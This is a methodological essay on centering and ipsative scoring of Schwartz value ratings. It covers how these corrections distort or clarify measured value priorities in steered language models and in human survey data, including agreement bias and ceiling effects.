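Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues (1997), in *Value priorities and social desirability*, tried to separate the two for social desirability. They gave a value survey and a standard test of socially desirable answering to 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish students. If desirability were a bias, people who scored high on it should rate all values as more important and should copy the priorities of those around them. If it reflected a real need for approval, they should favor values that keep the peace, such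 as conformity and benevolence, over values that disturb it, such as stimulation and power. The results supported the account based on real needs. There was weak evidence that desirability raised ratings in general and none that people copied others' priorities. (Schwartz's later chapter puts it more strongly and calls desirability "unrelated" to rating values as important.)

Whichever account is right, centering leaves most of this effect in place, because the effect changes the order of the values more than their average. In *The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values*, a small study with 73 participants, people who tried harder to make a good impression scored higher on benevolence and universalism and lower on power and achievement, even with centered ratings. Their scores on reaction-time tests of the same values were not significantly related to impression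 management.

### Two readings of a general rise in a model

A steered model's average score, like a person's average rating, can reflect either style or substance. Suppose a user asks for a good way to travel home for the weekend, and the unsteered model suggests a cheap night bus. After steering toward benevolence, the model suggests the same bus but adds that family time is precious, that traveling alone builds independence, and that safety comes first. Its scores on three values go up because of a habit of wording, although its recommendation is unchanged.

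Alternatively, the steered model recommends a train that costs $40 more because it arrives in time for a grandmother's birthday. In other conversations, it accepts similar costs for safety or adventure. The order of its values hasn't changed, but each now counts for more against money and convenience. That would be the model's version of value-guidedness, so it would be wrong to call it style.

People's choices can differ from the values they state. *The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values* describes an experiment by Dentale and colleagues in which participants divided fictitious money between themselves and someone else. Reaction-time measures of benevolence were related to how much participants gave, while the questionnaire was related only to how generous they said they were.

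A dilemma between two values wouldn't show whether both have become more important to a model by the same amount or only its wording has changed, because the balance between them would be the same either way. A better test sets one value against money. The researcher offers the model a cheap option and a more expensive one that serves the value, then raises the price of the second until the model switches to the cheap one. Asking for the choice without an explanation leaves no text in which the model could merely sound more principled.

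If the model's free text scores higher on every value after steering but its switching prices stay the same, the general rise comes from wording. If its switching prices rise for benevolence, achievement, security and stimulation alike, values influence its decisions more than before. If they rise only for benevolence and closely related values, its priorities have shifted.

Steering might make the model more willing to spend money in general, so the test should include some expensive options that serve no particular value. In Schwartz's theory, wealth is also one of the goals that define power, so a model that had merely come to care less about power might pay more for everything else. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with options that require time or effort instead of money.

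## How within-person centering works, and how it has been applied to models

A ranking shows which values matter more to someone, and a rating also shows how much each one matters. As Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, researchers can derive priorities from ratings, usually by within-person centering. This means subtracting an average from each rating, and the result depends on whose average the researcher subtracts. That choice is rarely in doubt in a survey of people, but a study of models has several candidates, and subtracting one of them removes none of a general rise in scores caused by steering.

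### The procedure

GESIS gives the steps for centering value scores in the European Social Survey. The researcher reverses the ratings if necessary, so that higher numbers mean greater importance, and averages the items that belong to each value. The researcher then averages all of the respondent's item ratings and subtracts that average from each value score.

The table applies this to an invented respondent to the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. The 40 ratings add up to 160, so they average 4.0. The ten value scores average slightly less, at 3.8.

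| Value | Items | Score | Score minus item average | Score minus value average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 6 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Benevolence | 4 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Self-direction | 4 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Conformity | 4 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Security | 5 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Tradition | 4 | 3 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Achievement | 4 | 3 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Hedonism | 3 | 3 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Stimulation | 3 | 3 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
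| Power | 3 | 2 | −2.0 | −1.8 |

The two averages differ because universalism has six items and power has three, so an average over items gives universalism twice the weight of power. Within one profile the choice hardly matters, since it shifts all ten scores by the same 0.2.

The choice between averaging over items and averaging over values matters a little more when a researcher compares steering toward different values. If steering raises universalism by one point and changes nothing else, the item average rises by 6/40, or 0.15, and the centered score gains 0.85. The same rise in power gives a gain of 0.925. With an average over values, both gain 0.9, so universalism is not penalized for having more items. An equal rise in all ten values disappears under either method.

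Some instruments avoid the problem. The 57-item questionnaire has three items for each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values, and the judge in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* gives one rating per value.

Centering is standard enough that *R/pvq40.R*, an R script for scoring the 40-item version, does it by default. Papers on models don't always describe it clearly. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024) had models answer questionnaires as randomly generated personas, and it describes the correction as averaging the ratings "across all items for each dimension". Taken literally, that average is the value's own score, so subtracting it would leave zero for every value. The study probably used the standard calculation, but the description doesn't confirm it.

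### Other ways to correct

Ronald Fischer published a classification of these corrections in 2004, and Fischer and Milfont (2010) presented it as a grid in *Standardization in psychological research*. The grid sorts corrections by the statistic they use, which can be the average, the spread (usually the standard deviation) or both, and by the set of scores that statistic is calculated from. In the version below, x is a score, m is an average and s is a spread.

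| Statistic | One person, all values | One value, all people in a group | All people and all values in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | x − m(person) | x − m(value) | x − m(group) |
| Spread | x / s(person) | x / s(value) | x / s(group) |
| Both | (x − m(person)) / s(person) | (x − m(value)) / s(value) | (x − m(group)) / s(group) |

The article's sample code for the bottom row has a misplaced bracket and subtracts m/s from x, so the formulas are safer to follow. Fischer's grid also has a column for correcting twice, first by person and then by group.

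Only the person column removes an individual's habit of rating everything highly. The middle column shows whether someone cares more about benevolence than other people do, but anyone who rates everything highly still scores high on all ten values. The group column removes a difference in overall level between groups, such as two countries, but keeps the differences between individuals.

Dividing by the person's spread is meant to remove extreme responding, but in steering experiments it also hides the kind of change that steering is supposed to produce. In the earlier four-value example, outcome B raised benevolence from 1.5 to 3.5 points above the profile's average. That also widened the profile's spread from 1.12 to 2.29, so after division benevolence rises only from 1.34 to 1.53. No value can score above the square root of K − 1 on this measure, where K is the number of values, however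 strongly the model favors it. That limit is 1.73 for a four-value profile and 3 for a ten-value profile.

Using the average as a covariate is a more flexible correction. The researcher fits a line across respondents that predicts each value score from the respondent's average, a + b·m, and keeps the part of the score that the line doesn't predict:

x − (a + b·m)

Centering amounts to fixing b at 1, as if every value score rose by one point for each one-point rise in the person's average. In practice, centering and the covariate method may give very similar results. Borg and Bardi correlated ten values with eight survey questions in their European sample, and the centered and covariate versions of each correlation never differed by more than .06.

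A factor model goes further and estimates the common influence. Each score is L·f plus a remainder, where f is the respondent's level on the common factor and L is the loading, or how strongly the factor affects that value's score. Removing L·f changes some scores more than others because the loadings vary. On the first principal component, which is nearly the same as the average rating, Borg and Bardi found loadings from .47 to .68 in the European sample and from −.01 to .75 among 75 Iranian students. The common factor barely affects a value with a loading near zero, but centering still adjusts that value's score for it. Fischer and Milfont prefer to model a response style directly and estimate its effect, rather than remove it without knowing how large it is.

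Unequal loadings matter for models too. In the earlier example, the judge over-scores warm text, especially for benevolence, so centering leaves a false shift in priorities. A factor with the right loadings would remove that shift. But the loadings would have to be estimated from texts that differ in warmth and not in priorities, or the factor might also remove a real change. One steered and one unsteered profile are far too little data for this.

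Response length can also affect some values more than others. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) scores candidate responses by the log-probability that a model assigns to them, and long responses get lower totals because they contain more tokens. If the responses for one value are longer than the rest, that value scores lower, and centering doesn't correct the difference. Across eight models, the average rank correlation between these value profiles and those from the 40-item questionnaire was .31 with total log-probabilities and about zero with per-token averages.

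### The choice of correction changes the answer

Mayer and Siegenthaler (2017), in *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Styles in the Value of Children Study*, tried several corrections on ratings of family values by about 4,500 mothers in 16 cultural groups. Culture explained 23% of the variation in the raw scores. That fell to 8% when they centered each mother's ratings, 9% when they also divided by the spread of her ratings, and about 15% when they used acquiescence as a covariate. Nobody has an objective measure of how much these mothers value family, so the data can't show which figure is closest to the truth.

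The choice of items to average can matter more than the formula. *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Bias using Ipsatization and Response Style Indicators* (Mayer, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same project, ranked 17 groups of mothers on family values. Czech mothers came seventh on the raw scores. They came first after centering on all 137 items of the questionnaire, and thirteenth after centering on 15 randomly chosen items about other subjects. Mayer concludes that the average over the whole questionnaire mixed content with style. Czech mothers had the lowest average over all the items but one of the highest over the 15, which is hard to explain by a general habit of agreeing.

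Mayer suggests that centering may be safer when a theory determines which items belong together, as Schwartz's does. This is somewhat reassuring for studies that score all ten values, but not for a study that scores only benevolence and a few values close to it on the circle, because that study's average would consist largely of what the steering is meant to raise.

### Whose average?

In a steering experiment, the "person" could be the model, the model under one condition, or a single response. In outcome A of the four-value example, every score rose by 2. The profile averaged 3.5 before steering and 5.5 after, so the average over both conditions was 4.5.

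| Average subtracted | Benevolence, unsteered | Benevolence, steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| The model's average over both conditions | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Each condition's own average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Centering on the model doesn't change the steering effect, because it subtracts the same 4.5 from both scores and the 4.5 cancels when the researcher takes the difference. This is true for any numbers. Model-level centering is still useful for comparing different models, because some may score higher on everything than others. But it can't remove a rise that happened within one model, and readers can't tell from the word "centered" in a methods section whether the researchers dealt with that.

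Centering each response on its own average usually gives the same result as centering each condition, and the results are identical if the judge scores every response on all the values. In Mayer and Siegenthaler's data, centering individual mothers and centering whole cultures produced group averages that agreed to within 0.01. The differences reached 0.04 when they also divided by the spread, because dividing before averaging isn't equivalent to dividing afterward.

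Centering each response separately does make a difference when the judge scores only some of the values. If the judge scores a response only on benevolence (6) and achievement (2), centering turns those scores into +2 and −2, which show only which value the response favored and by how much.

### Two levels of centering in CFProbe

Zhang and colleagues use both model-level and condition-level centering, in different parts of their paper. Their test, CFProbe (Conflict-driven Value Probing), has 12 pairs of values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, such as achievement and benevolence, with three scenarios for each pair. In one scenario, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse and would lose the record by stopping to help.

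GPT-4o turned each scenario into five questions for each type of prompt, 1,440 in all. Neutral prompts ask what the people involved should do and why. Persona prompts ask for advice from someone on one side of the conflict, for example an athlete focused on legacy and records. Pressure prompts are urgent, and framing prompts invite the model to defend or criticize a value. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered all the questions.

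GPT-4o was also the judge. It rated each response on only the two values in conflict, scoring from 1 to 6 how much the response's author resembled someone who holds that value as a core principle. Its scores correlated at .75 with those of three student annotators, about as well as the students agreed with each other (.76).

That gives 2,880 scores per model. The first level of centering subtracts the average of all 2,880 from every score, then averages the results for each value v in each condition c. The second level subtracts the average of the ten resulting scores in that condition:

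S(c, v) = average score for v in c − average of all the model's scores

P(c, v) = S(c, v) − average of S(c, v) over the ten values

S is centered on the model and P on the model under one condition. The first step doesn't change P, because it shifts all ten scores by the same amount and the second step removes that shift. The two levels also weight the values differently. Four values appear in three conflicts each and the other six appear in two, so the first average counts some values more than others, as an average over questionnaire items does.

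Zhang and colleagues use P for the changes under pressure and for the comparison with a questionnaire, but only S for the persona results. An exploratory comparison using P suggests that training has a large effect on the changes under pressure. The relative priority of power rose under pressure by 2.97 in Qwen2.5-32B before instruction tuning and by 0.77 in the tuned version.

### What the persona results show without the second level

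The average S for a value was 1.68 when the persona supported that value and −0.78 when it supported the opposing value. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the scores were in the expected order, with the neutral prompt in between. Of the other seven, four were ties and three were small reversals.

Suppose that playing any persona makes a model's writing more value-laden, which raises every score by 0.5. The scores with a supporting persona ("for") and an opposing one ("against") would both rise by the same amount, so the gap of 2.46 between them would not change. The neutral prompt has no persona, so the gap between "for" and neutral would grow by 0.5 without any change in priorities.

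The full ordering is also hard to explain by a uniform rise, which would push the "against" score above the neutral one, but the neutral score was higher in 97 of the 100 combinations.

The table averages the published scores over the ten models for four of the values, and for all ten values together.

| Value | For | Neutral | Against | For minus neutral | Neutral minus against | For minus against |
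|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2.29 | 2.07 | −0.59 | 0.22 | 2.66 | 2.88 |
| Self-direction | 1.85 | 1.30 | −0.33 | 0.55 | 1.63 | 2.18 |
| Security | 2.30 | 1.85 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Power | 1.34 | −1.69 | −1.86 | 3.03 | 0.17 | 3.20 |
| All ten | 1.68 | 0.44 | −0.78 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 2.46 |

The bottom row shows whether personas raised scores in general. Each persona is for one value in its conflict and against the other, so the average score under persona prompts is the midpoint of "for" and "against". That midpoint is 0.45, and the neutral average is 0.44. Personas therefore caused almost no general rise in the values that GPT-4o judged, and the missing second level mattered little here. GPT-4o didn't score the other eight values in any given response, so a rise in those would have gone undetected.

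The rows for single values show that comparing only "for" and neutral can also understate how far a value can be steered. A supporting persona raised benevolence by just 0.22, compared with 3.03 for power, but benevolence was already near the top of the scale under the neutral prompt. An opposing persona lowered it by 2.66.

The gap between "for" and "against" cancels only what the two personas have in common. If a compassionate athlete writes more warmly than one focused on records, any bias the judge has toward warm text stays in the gap.

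### Ranks

Zhang and colleagues also tried a blunter method on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. They told the model that one of the ten values was the single supreme principle governing its whole worldview. The named value then ranked first in all 20 cases. Two of the 20 were already first under the neutral prompt (security in GPT-5.2 and universalism in Qwen3-Max), but others started much lower. Hedonism, for example, rose from tenth to first in GPT-5.2.

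Adding the same amount to every score can't change their order, so a uniform rise can't explain these results, whichever average the researchers subtract. But ranks don't show how far one value outscores another, and a response style that raises some scores more than others can change the order. The prompt is also much stronger than the ones people normally use to steer a model, so the results are better evidence that priorities can change than of how much an ordinary instruction changes them.

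### When not to center

CFProbe's other measure rates the attitude expressed in a response toward a value, from −2 for strong criticism to +2 for strong support. Zhang and colleagues left these scores uncentered because zero already represents a neutral stance. When they invited the models to criticize each value, universalism still averaged +0.79 and self-direction +0.57, while six values, including power and tradition, scored below zero in all ten models. After centering, a score above zero would only mean that the model treated the value more favorably than the others on average, and the model could still be criticizing it.

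GESIS likewise recommends raw scores for some purposes, such as studying how the values relate to one another or entering several of them into one regression.

### From questionnaire to dilemma

The comparison with a questionnaire does need the second level. Each model rated how well the 40 portraits in Schwartz's questionnaire matched its own principles, and Zhang and colleagues compared that profile with the one from neutral dilemmas. The general level of the scores could easily differ between two such different tasks. These are the main shifts in P:

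| Value | Average shift | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities. The move does not seem to result from which values the dilemmas set against each other, even though a value looks stronger next to an unpopular one. The dilemmas set both benevolence and universalism against power and achievement, but the two moved in opposite directions. So did tradition and conformity, which are both set against self-direction, stimulation and hedonism.

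A more plausible complication is the questionnaire prompt, which instructed the models to compare each portrait with the behavioral guidelines they were trained to follow. One of the conformity portraits describes a person who thinks people should follow rules at all times, even when no one is watching. Comparing that portrait with its guidelines gives a model an obvious reason to agree with it, but no reason to side with social convention in a dilemma about someone else's life. Part of the fall in conformity may therefore come from the prompt. Centering can't correct for this, because the prompt would raise conformity much more than the other values.

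## What centered scores cannot show

When a researcher subtracts the average of ten value scores from each of them, the results always add up to zero. Only nine of the ten numbers can then vary freely, since anyone who knows nine of them can work out the tenth. In 1944 the psychologist Raymond Cattell named such scores ipsative, from the Latin for "self", because they compare a person's attributes only with that person's other attributes. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, uses a mathematical definition: scores are ipsative if they add up to the same constant for every person. (Some tests that make respondents choose between options produce scores like this directly.)

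The fixed total complicates steering experiments. If one centered score rises, at least one other must fall, regardless of how steering changed the model.

### Falls that never happened

Suppose steering raises a model's benevolence score by 2 and leaves its other nine scores unchanged. The average score rises by 0.2, so the centered score for benevolence rises by 1.8 and each of the others falls by 0.2. A reader who sees only the centered scores may conclude that steering suppressed the other nine values.

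Very different changes can produce the same centered scores:

| Change in the raw scores | Benevolence, centered | Each other value, centered |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence +2, the others unchanged | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Benevolence +3, the others +1 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Benevolence +1, the others −1 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Benevolence unchanged, the others −2 | +1.8 | −0.2 |

The bottom row would worry a developer most. Steering toward benevolence left benevolence unchanged and lowered security, universalism and every other value by 2 points, but the centered scores show the same small dip as when no raw score fell.

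Centering distorts scores more when the list of values is short. In Pan and colleagues' four-value climate test, the technology and economics persona lowered the other three values by 0.58 on average, while the social justice persona lowered them by only 0.08. After centering, the average drops are 0.78 and 0.72, so the two personas look almost the same.

Leaving the target out of the average does not solve the problem. It only multiplies the target's score by k/(k − 1) for k values, so the rise of 1.8 becomes 2. If the researcher compares every value with the other nine, the false falls get slightly larger. Benevolence is included in the average for every other value, so each of those values falls by 2/9, or 0.22.

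Subtracting the average of the nine off-target values from all ten scores removes the false falls in this example, but only if that average did not change. If universalism had also risen by 1, the other eight off-target values would each seem to fall by 0.11.

Centering doesn't affect the gap between two values in the same profile, because it subtracts the same number from both. Researchers can use this to test for real suppression. In Schwartz's circle, achievement is opposite benevolence and security is closer to it, so steering toward benevolence should lower achievement more than security. Centering alone would lower both by the same amount, so it can't explain a larger fall in achievement.

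### Correlations that come from the arithmetic

Centering also changes how values correlate across people, models or steering conditions. Suppose k centered scores all have the same variance, s². Their sum is always zero, so the variance of the sum is zero as well. The variance of a sum equals all the variances plus all the covariances, which gives

k·s² + k(k − 1)·c = 0

where c is the average covariance between two different scores. Dividing c by s² gives the average correlation, −1/(k − 1). That is −0.11 for ten values, −0.33 for four and −0.06 for nineteen. For two values it is −1, so if a judge scores each response on only two values, centering each response makes them look like perfect opposites.

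Clemans proves that if the original scores all correlate equally with one another, every pair has a correlation of −1/(k − 1) after centering, whatever the original correlation was. With ten values, the centered correlation is −0.11 whether the original scores were uncorrelated or correlated at 0.5.

A tendency to agree can hide a real opposition between values, as described earlier, but centering can make unrelated values look opposed. For example, a correlation of −0.11 between centered benevolence and centered achievement is no evidence that the two conflict, because unrelated values would show the same correlation after centering. A much stronger negative correlation, such as −0.5, would be evidence of a conflict.

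The same problem affects factor analysis. Dunlap and Cornwell (1994), in *FACTOR-ANALYSIS OF IPSATIVE MEASURES*, show that a constant total is enough to produce k − 1 artificial factors, each contrasting some measures with others. They conclude that researchers shouldn't factor-analyze ipsative data. Moeller (2015), in *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies*, extends the warning to multiple regression and cites Closs (1996), a standard reference on the subject along with Hicks (1970). These artificial contrasts may partly explain why centering made Hoessler's circle clearer even though her data had no general factor to remove.

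The covariances of the ten centered values with any outside measure, such as well-being, also add up to zero. If some values go with higher well-being, others must go with lower well-being. In Borg and Bardi's European data, the correlation between tradition and optimism was .02 before centering and −.11 after it. The negative correlation means that people who rate tradition highly are less optimistic than one would expect from how highly they rate values in general, not that they are less optimistic than other people.

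Discarding the average can also make predictions worse. Clemans used six tests, including vocabulary, spelling and mathematics, to predict the grades of 129 students at the University of Washington. The best weighted combination of the original scores correlated with grades at .591. The best combination of ipsative scores correlated at only .470, lower than the social studies test alone (.529). Dropping any one of the six ipsative scores made no difference, because the other five contained the same information.

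Centering removes a student's average over six tests, which is a good indicator of general ability, and general ability matters for grades. Clemans's result can't settle whether the average over ten values contains anything comparable, which is the same dispute about value-guidedness. But it shows what researchers would lose by centering if that average reflects more than response style.

### A uniform push against the top of the scale

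Centering removes a general rise only if the top of the scale doesn't limit any score. Suppose steering would raise two values' scores by 2 points each, but the scale ends at 6. A score of 5.5 rises only to 6, while a score of 2.5 rises to 4.5. The gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 1.5, so the higher value seems to lose priority even though steering pushed both equally.

The effect on a whole profile can be large. The table below shows the invented respondent's scores from the previous section after adding 2 to each and capping the results at 6.

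| Value | Before | After | Raw change | Centered change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 6 | 6 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Benevolence | 5 | 6 | +1 | −0.6 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 6 | +1 | −0.6 |
| Conformity, security | 4 | 6 | +2 | +0.4 |
| Tradition, achievement, hedonism, stimulation | 3 | 5 | +2 | +0.4 |
| Power | 2 | 4 | +2 | +0.4 |

Every value received the same push and no raw score fell, but the centered scores make it look as if the respondent has turned away from universalism and benevolence and toward power.

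Language models are prone to this ceiling effect because the values that researchers most often want to raise already score highly, as benevolence did in GPT-4o. Han and colleagues' vectors raised questionnaire scores by around 2 points on average, but a value that starts at 4.5 cannot rise that much. A fall in the centered score for benevolence could therefore be a side effect of steering that raised the scores for all values.

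An average well below 6 doesn't rule out the problem. If a model rates four items 6, 6, 2 and 2, the value's score is 4. A push of 2 points moves only the two low items, so the score rises by 1 instead of 2. Researchers therefore need to check how many individual ratings are at the maximum, as well as the averages.

When ratings reach the top of the scale, no later calculation can fully recover the lost information. Statisticians call such data censored, because a rating of 6 only means "6 or more". Dividing each gain by the available room doesn't solve the problem. In the two-value example, the higher value would have gained 100% of the available room and the lower one 57%, which reverses the error without removing it. Steering in the other direction as well, as Zhang and colleagues did with their opposing personas, is more informative.

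### Which model cares more?

Centered scores can't show that one model's outputs express benevolence more strongly than another's. Suppose model A scores 5.5 on benevolence and 5 on each of the other nine values, while model B scores 4 on benevolence and 2 on each of the others. After centering, benevolence is at +0.45 in A and +1.8 in B. Benevolence has more priority relative to the other values in B, but A has the higher raw score. Clemans shows the same kind of reversal with test scores for two fictitious students.

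Abdi (2022), in *Ipsative Data*, gives a more extreme example, in which two people rank three occupations in the same order, but one would love to do any of them and the other dreads all three. Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon had already warned about this problem in the manual for their *Study of Values*, an early test of six values. As Clemans quotes them, the test doesn't measure a person's total "value energy", so an apathetic person's highest value may be weaker than the lowest value of someone who holds all six strongly.

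Raw scores don't fully solve the problem, because A may simply use higher numbers than B. Centering removes that source of error but can hide a real difference in how important the models rate values overall. *On being better than average in values*, a study of whether people think they hold values more strongly than others do, sensibly uses raw scores in its main analysis, because its question concerns absolute importance. It uses centered scores as a check, and the results were very similar.

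Moeller describes a similar problem in studies that follow people over time. Standardizing scores separately at each time point makes every time point's average zero. If a child's interest in school fell between first and third grade along with everyone else's, the standardized scores would show no fall. Centering each steering condition on its own average likewise makes every condition's average zero, so those averages cannot show whether steering made the model more value-laden overall.

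### The list of values matters

A centered score depends on which other values the researcher decided to measure. Suppose steering raises benevolence by 2 and its neighbors universalism and tradition by 1 each, lowers power and achievement by 1 each, and leaves security and the other four values alone. Three research teams measure the same model with different lists:

| Values on the list | Benevolence, centered change | Security, centered change |
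|---|---|---|
| All ten | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Benevolence, universalism, tradition, security | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Benevolence, achievement, power, security | +2.0 | 0 |

The team with the second list would report half the effect on benevolence that the team with the third list found, along with a large fall in security, even though security never changed. All three teams would agree that benevolence rose 2 points relative to security, because the gap between two values doesn't depend on the rest of the list.

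Using a shared list of values, such as Schwartz's, makes studies easier to compare, but it doesn't make the list correct. A test of workplace values may have several items about achievement and none about tradition, and its average will reflect that choice.

Clemans invented four scores for each of ten people, with the fourth score the same for everyone. After he made the scores ipsative, the fourth varied the most, with a standard deviation of 7.29 against 3.65 for the next highest. People with low scores on the other three now seemed to have high fourth scores. When he left out the fourth score and repeated the calculation, the new ipsative versions of the other three correlated with the earlier ones at only .71, .68 and .34.

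A judge model could easily produce such a constant by giving every response the lowest possible score for power. Centered power would then fall whenever steering made the text express other values more strongly, and rise when the text expressed them less strongly. A plot of the centered scores would show power changing with every steering prompt, even though the judge never detected power in any response.

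Clemans also warns against averaging scores with very different spreads. If a judge's scores for benevolence range from 1 to 9 and its scores for tradition only from 4 to 5, the average will mostly reflect benevolence. He recommends equalizing the spreads first, though he quotes the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's remark that doing so is "a confession of ignorance". Benevolence may really vary more than tradition, and equalizing the spreads would remove that difference.

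### When centering helps and when it hurts

Rudnev simulated value ratings to compare centered and uncentered scores against known true scores. When the data contained a factor common to all the values, centered scores were more accurate, except when the values were consistently and positively correlated with one another. In the 2020 version of the paper, centering tended to increase bias when the factors specific to each value correlated positively with one another or with the common factor. Leaving scores uncentered caused bias when the common factor varied a lot compared with the specific ones, and when the specific factors correlated negatively.

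The simple model used earlier for acquiescence explains most of this pattern. Each rating is the true importance of a value, t, plus a response style, r, that is the same for all of a person's values. The raw score is t + r, so its error is r. Centering removes r completely, but it also removes the person's average true importance, so the error is now that average. If the true scores have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of this error is

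(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Centering is more accurate when this number is smaller than the variance of the response style. These are the results for ten values:

| Average correlation between the true scores (ρ) | Variance of the error after centering |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |

When response style has a variance of 0.3, centering makes scores more accurate if the values are unrelated and less accurate if they correlate at 0.3. Values that correlate with the common factor will usually correlate with one another too, and that correlation makes centering less accurate.

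The top row matters for Schwartz's theory. If ten values were evenly spaced on a circle, and their correlations fell smoothly from 1 between a value and itself to −1 between opposite values, the average correlation between different values would be −0.11. Each person's true scores would then have the same average across the ten values, and centering would remove only response style. Centering is therefore safest if Schwartz is right that caring more about some values means caring less about others. If Borg and Bardi are right that some people care more about all values, the true scores correlate more positively, and centering removes part of what the scores should measure.

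The same reasoning applies to changes caused by steering. If a prompt's real gains and losses across the values cancel out, centering recovers them exactly. But if a prompt really raises benevolence, universalism and tradition by 2 points each and leaves the other seven values unchanged, the average real change is 0.6. The centered scores then show gains of 1.4 for those three values and losses of 0.6 for the other seven.

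Rudnev concludes that no general advice about centering is possible, since both using it and leaving it out can cause bias. The 2020 version suggests that researchers need an explicit theory of the common factor in their own setting. Earlier work had interpreted this factor as a nuisance, a response style, social desirability or a general level of motivation, but none of these had proved to be a full explanation. In steering experiments, researchers therefore have to explain why a general rise in scores should count as response style before treating the centered scores as more accurate.

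### The case for centering

The strongest defense of centering is that people who study values are usually asking about priorities. If a value's importance means its importance relative to the others, then a centered fall of 0.2 isn't an error. Each of the nine other values now counts for a little less compared with the profile's average, though it is a mistake to describe this as suppression.

*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* compares how raw and centered scores correlate with the frequency of everyday activities. The results were largely similar, but raw scores sometimes correlated with behavior that seemed irrelevant. For example, people with higher raw scores for self-direction in action reported more shopping. Raw scores for this value also lacked the expected negative correlation with religious practices. Centered scores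 gave the expected result in both cases. The paper concludes that centered scores are usually more informative because they more often reveal behavior that a value inhibits.

Finding more negative correlations after centering proves little, because centering forces the scores' covariances with any behavior to add up to zero, which tends to create negative correlations. Finding them where the theory predicted, as with self-direction and religion, is better evidence, because centering alone would not favor those pairs.

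Other researchers have good reasons not to center. *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* uses uncentered scores, partly because people's average ratings are linked to well-being, the outcome it studies. It also cites evidence that centering makes scales less internally consistent and makes it harder to show that a questionnaire works the same way across countries.

A similar trade-off appears in tests that are ipsative by design. *It's All Relative* (Chawota, 2026), a study of forced-choice personality tests, found that more ipsative scores were less valid measures of personality but shifted less when people faked their answers.

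In a steering experiment, researchers can avoid much of this loss of information by reporting the average they subtracted from each profile. Adding it back to the centered scores recovers the raw scores exactly. The four cases in the first table, which centering made identical, would then be easy to tell apart, because the profile's average changed by +0.2, +1.2, −0.8 and −1.8. Ceiling effects would remain, since the raw scores already contain them.

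## Agreement bias when models answer questionnaires

A respondent who rates every value highly may care about them all or may agree with whatever the questionnaire says. Centering the scores doesn't distinguish these cases, but pairing each statement with its opposite does, because only a respondent who agrees with everything will accept the opposites too.

### Balanced items

Suppose a model rates two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree): "Helping the people close to me is important" and "Helping the people close to me matters little". The midpoint of the scale is 3.5. Let c be the content score, meaning how far the model's view lies above the midpoint, and let b be its agreement bias. Then:

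rating of the statement = 3.5 + c + b

rating of the reversal = 3.5 − c + b

Averaging the two ratings cancels c, and taking half their difference cancels b:

b = (statement + reversal)/2 − 3.5

c = (statement − reversal)/2

| Statement | Reversal | Agreement bias | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | +2.5 | 0 |

If the questionnaire had only the first statement, the top row would score a point higher than the second, although their content is the same. The last two rows would get identical scores.

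The Portrait Values Questionnaire has no reversed items, so we can't detect agreement bias by checking whether a respondent says that helping friends matters both a lot and very little. Items for values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle are no substitute, because someone can sincerely find both tradition and stimulation important.

Researchers can give a model reversed items both before and after steering. Suppose the rating rises from 5 to 6 on the ordinary item and from 2 to 3 on the reversed one. The content score stays at 1.5 while the bias rises from 0 to 1, so the 1-point gain on the ordinary item is entirely agreement bias. If steering really made every value more important to the model, all the content scores would rise, but centering would remove that shared increase.

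Pairing statements with their reversals corrects for agreement bias imperfectly. A reversal is rarely an exact opposite, so researchers average over many pairs. Social desirability still affects the content score, because a respondent who wants to look kind will agree with a kind statement and disagree with its reversal. The cap at the top of the scale also distorts both scores. If the true content score is c = 2 and the true bias is b = 1, the rating of the original statement should be 6.5 but is capped at 6, so the formulas give a bias of 0.75 and a content score of 1.75.

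### Bias in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this method to 56 models and 20,993 people. All of them answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reversals.

If respondents differ mainly in personality, those who agree more with the ordinary items for a trait should agree less with the reversed items. If they differ mainly in agreement bias, those who agree more with one set should also agree more with the other. Across the five traits, the correlation between average agreement with the two sets ranged from −.69 to −.82 among people and from +.61 to +.81 among models. If bias and personality are independent, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the stable differences between respondents, where r is this correlation, which gives 9–16%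 for people and 81–90% for models.

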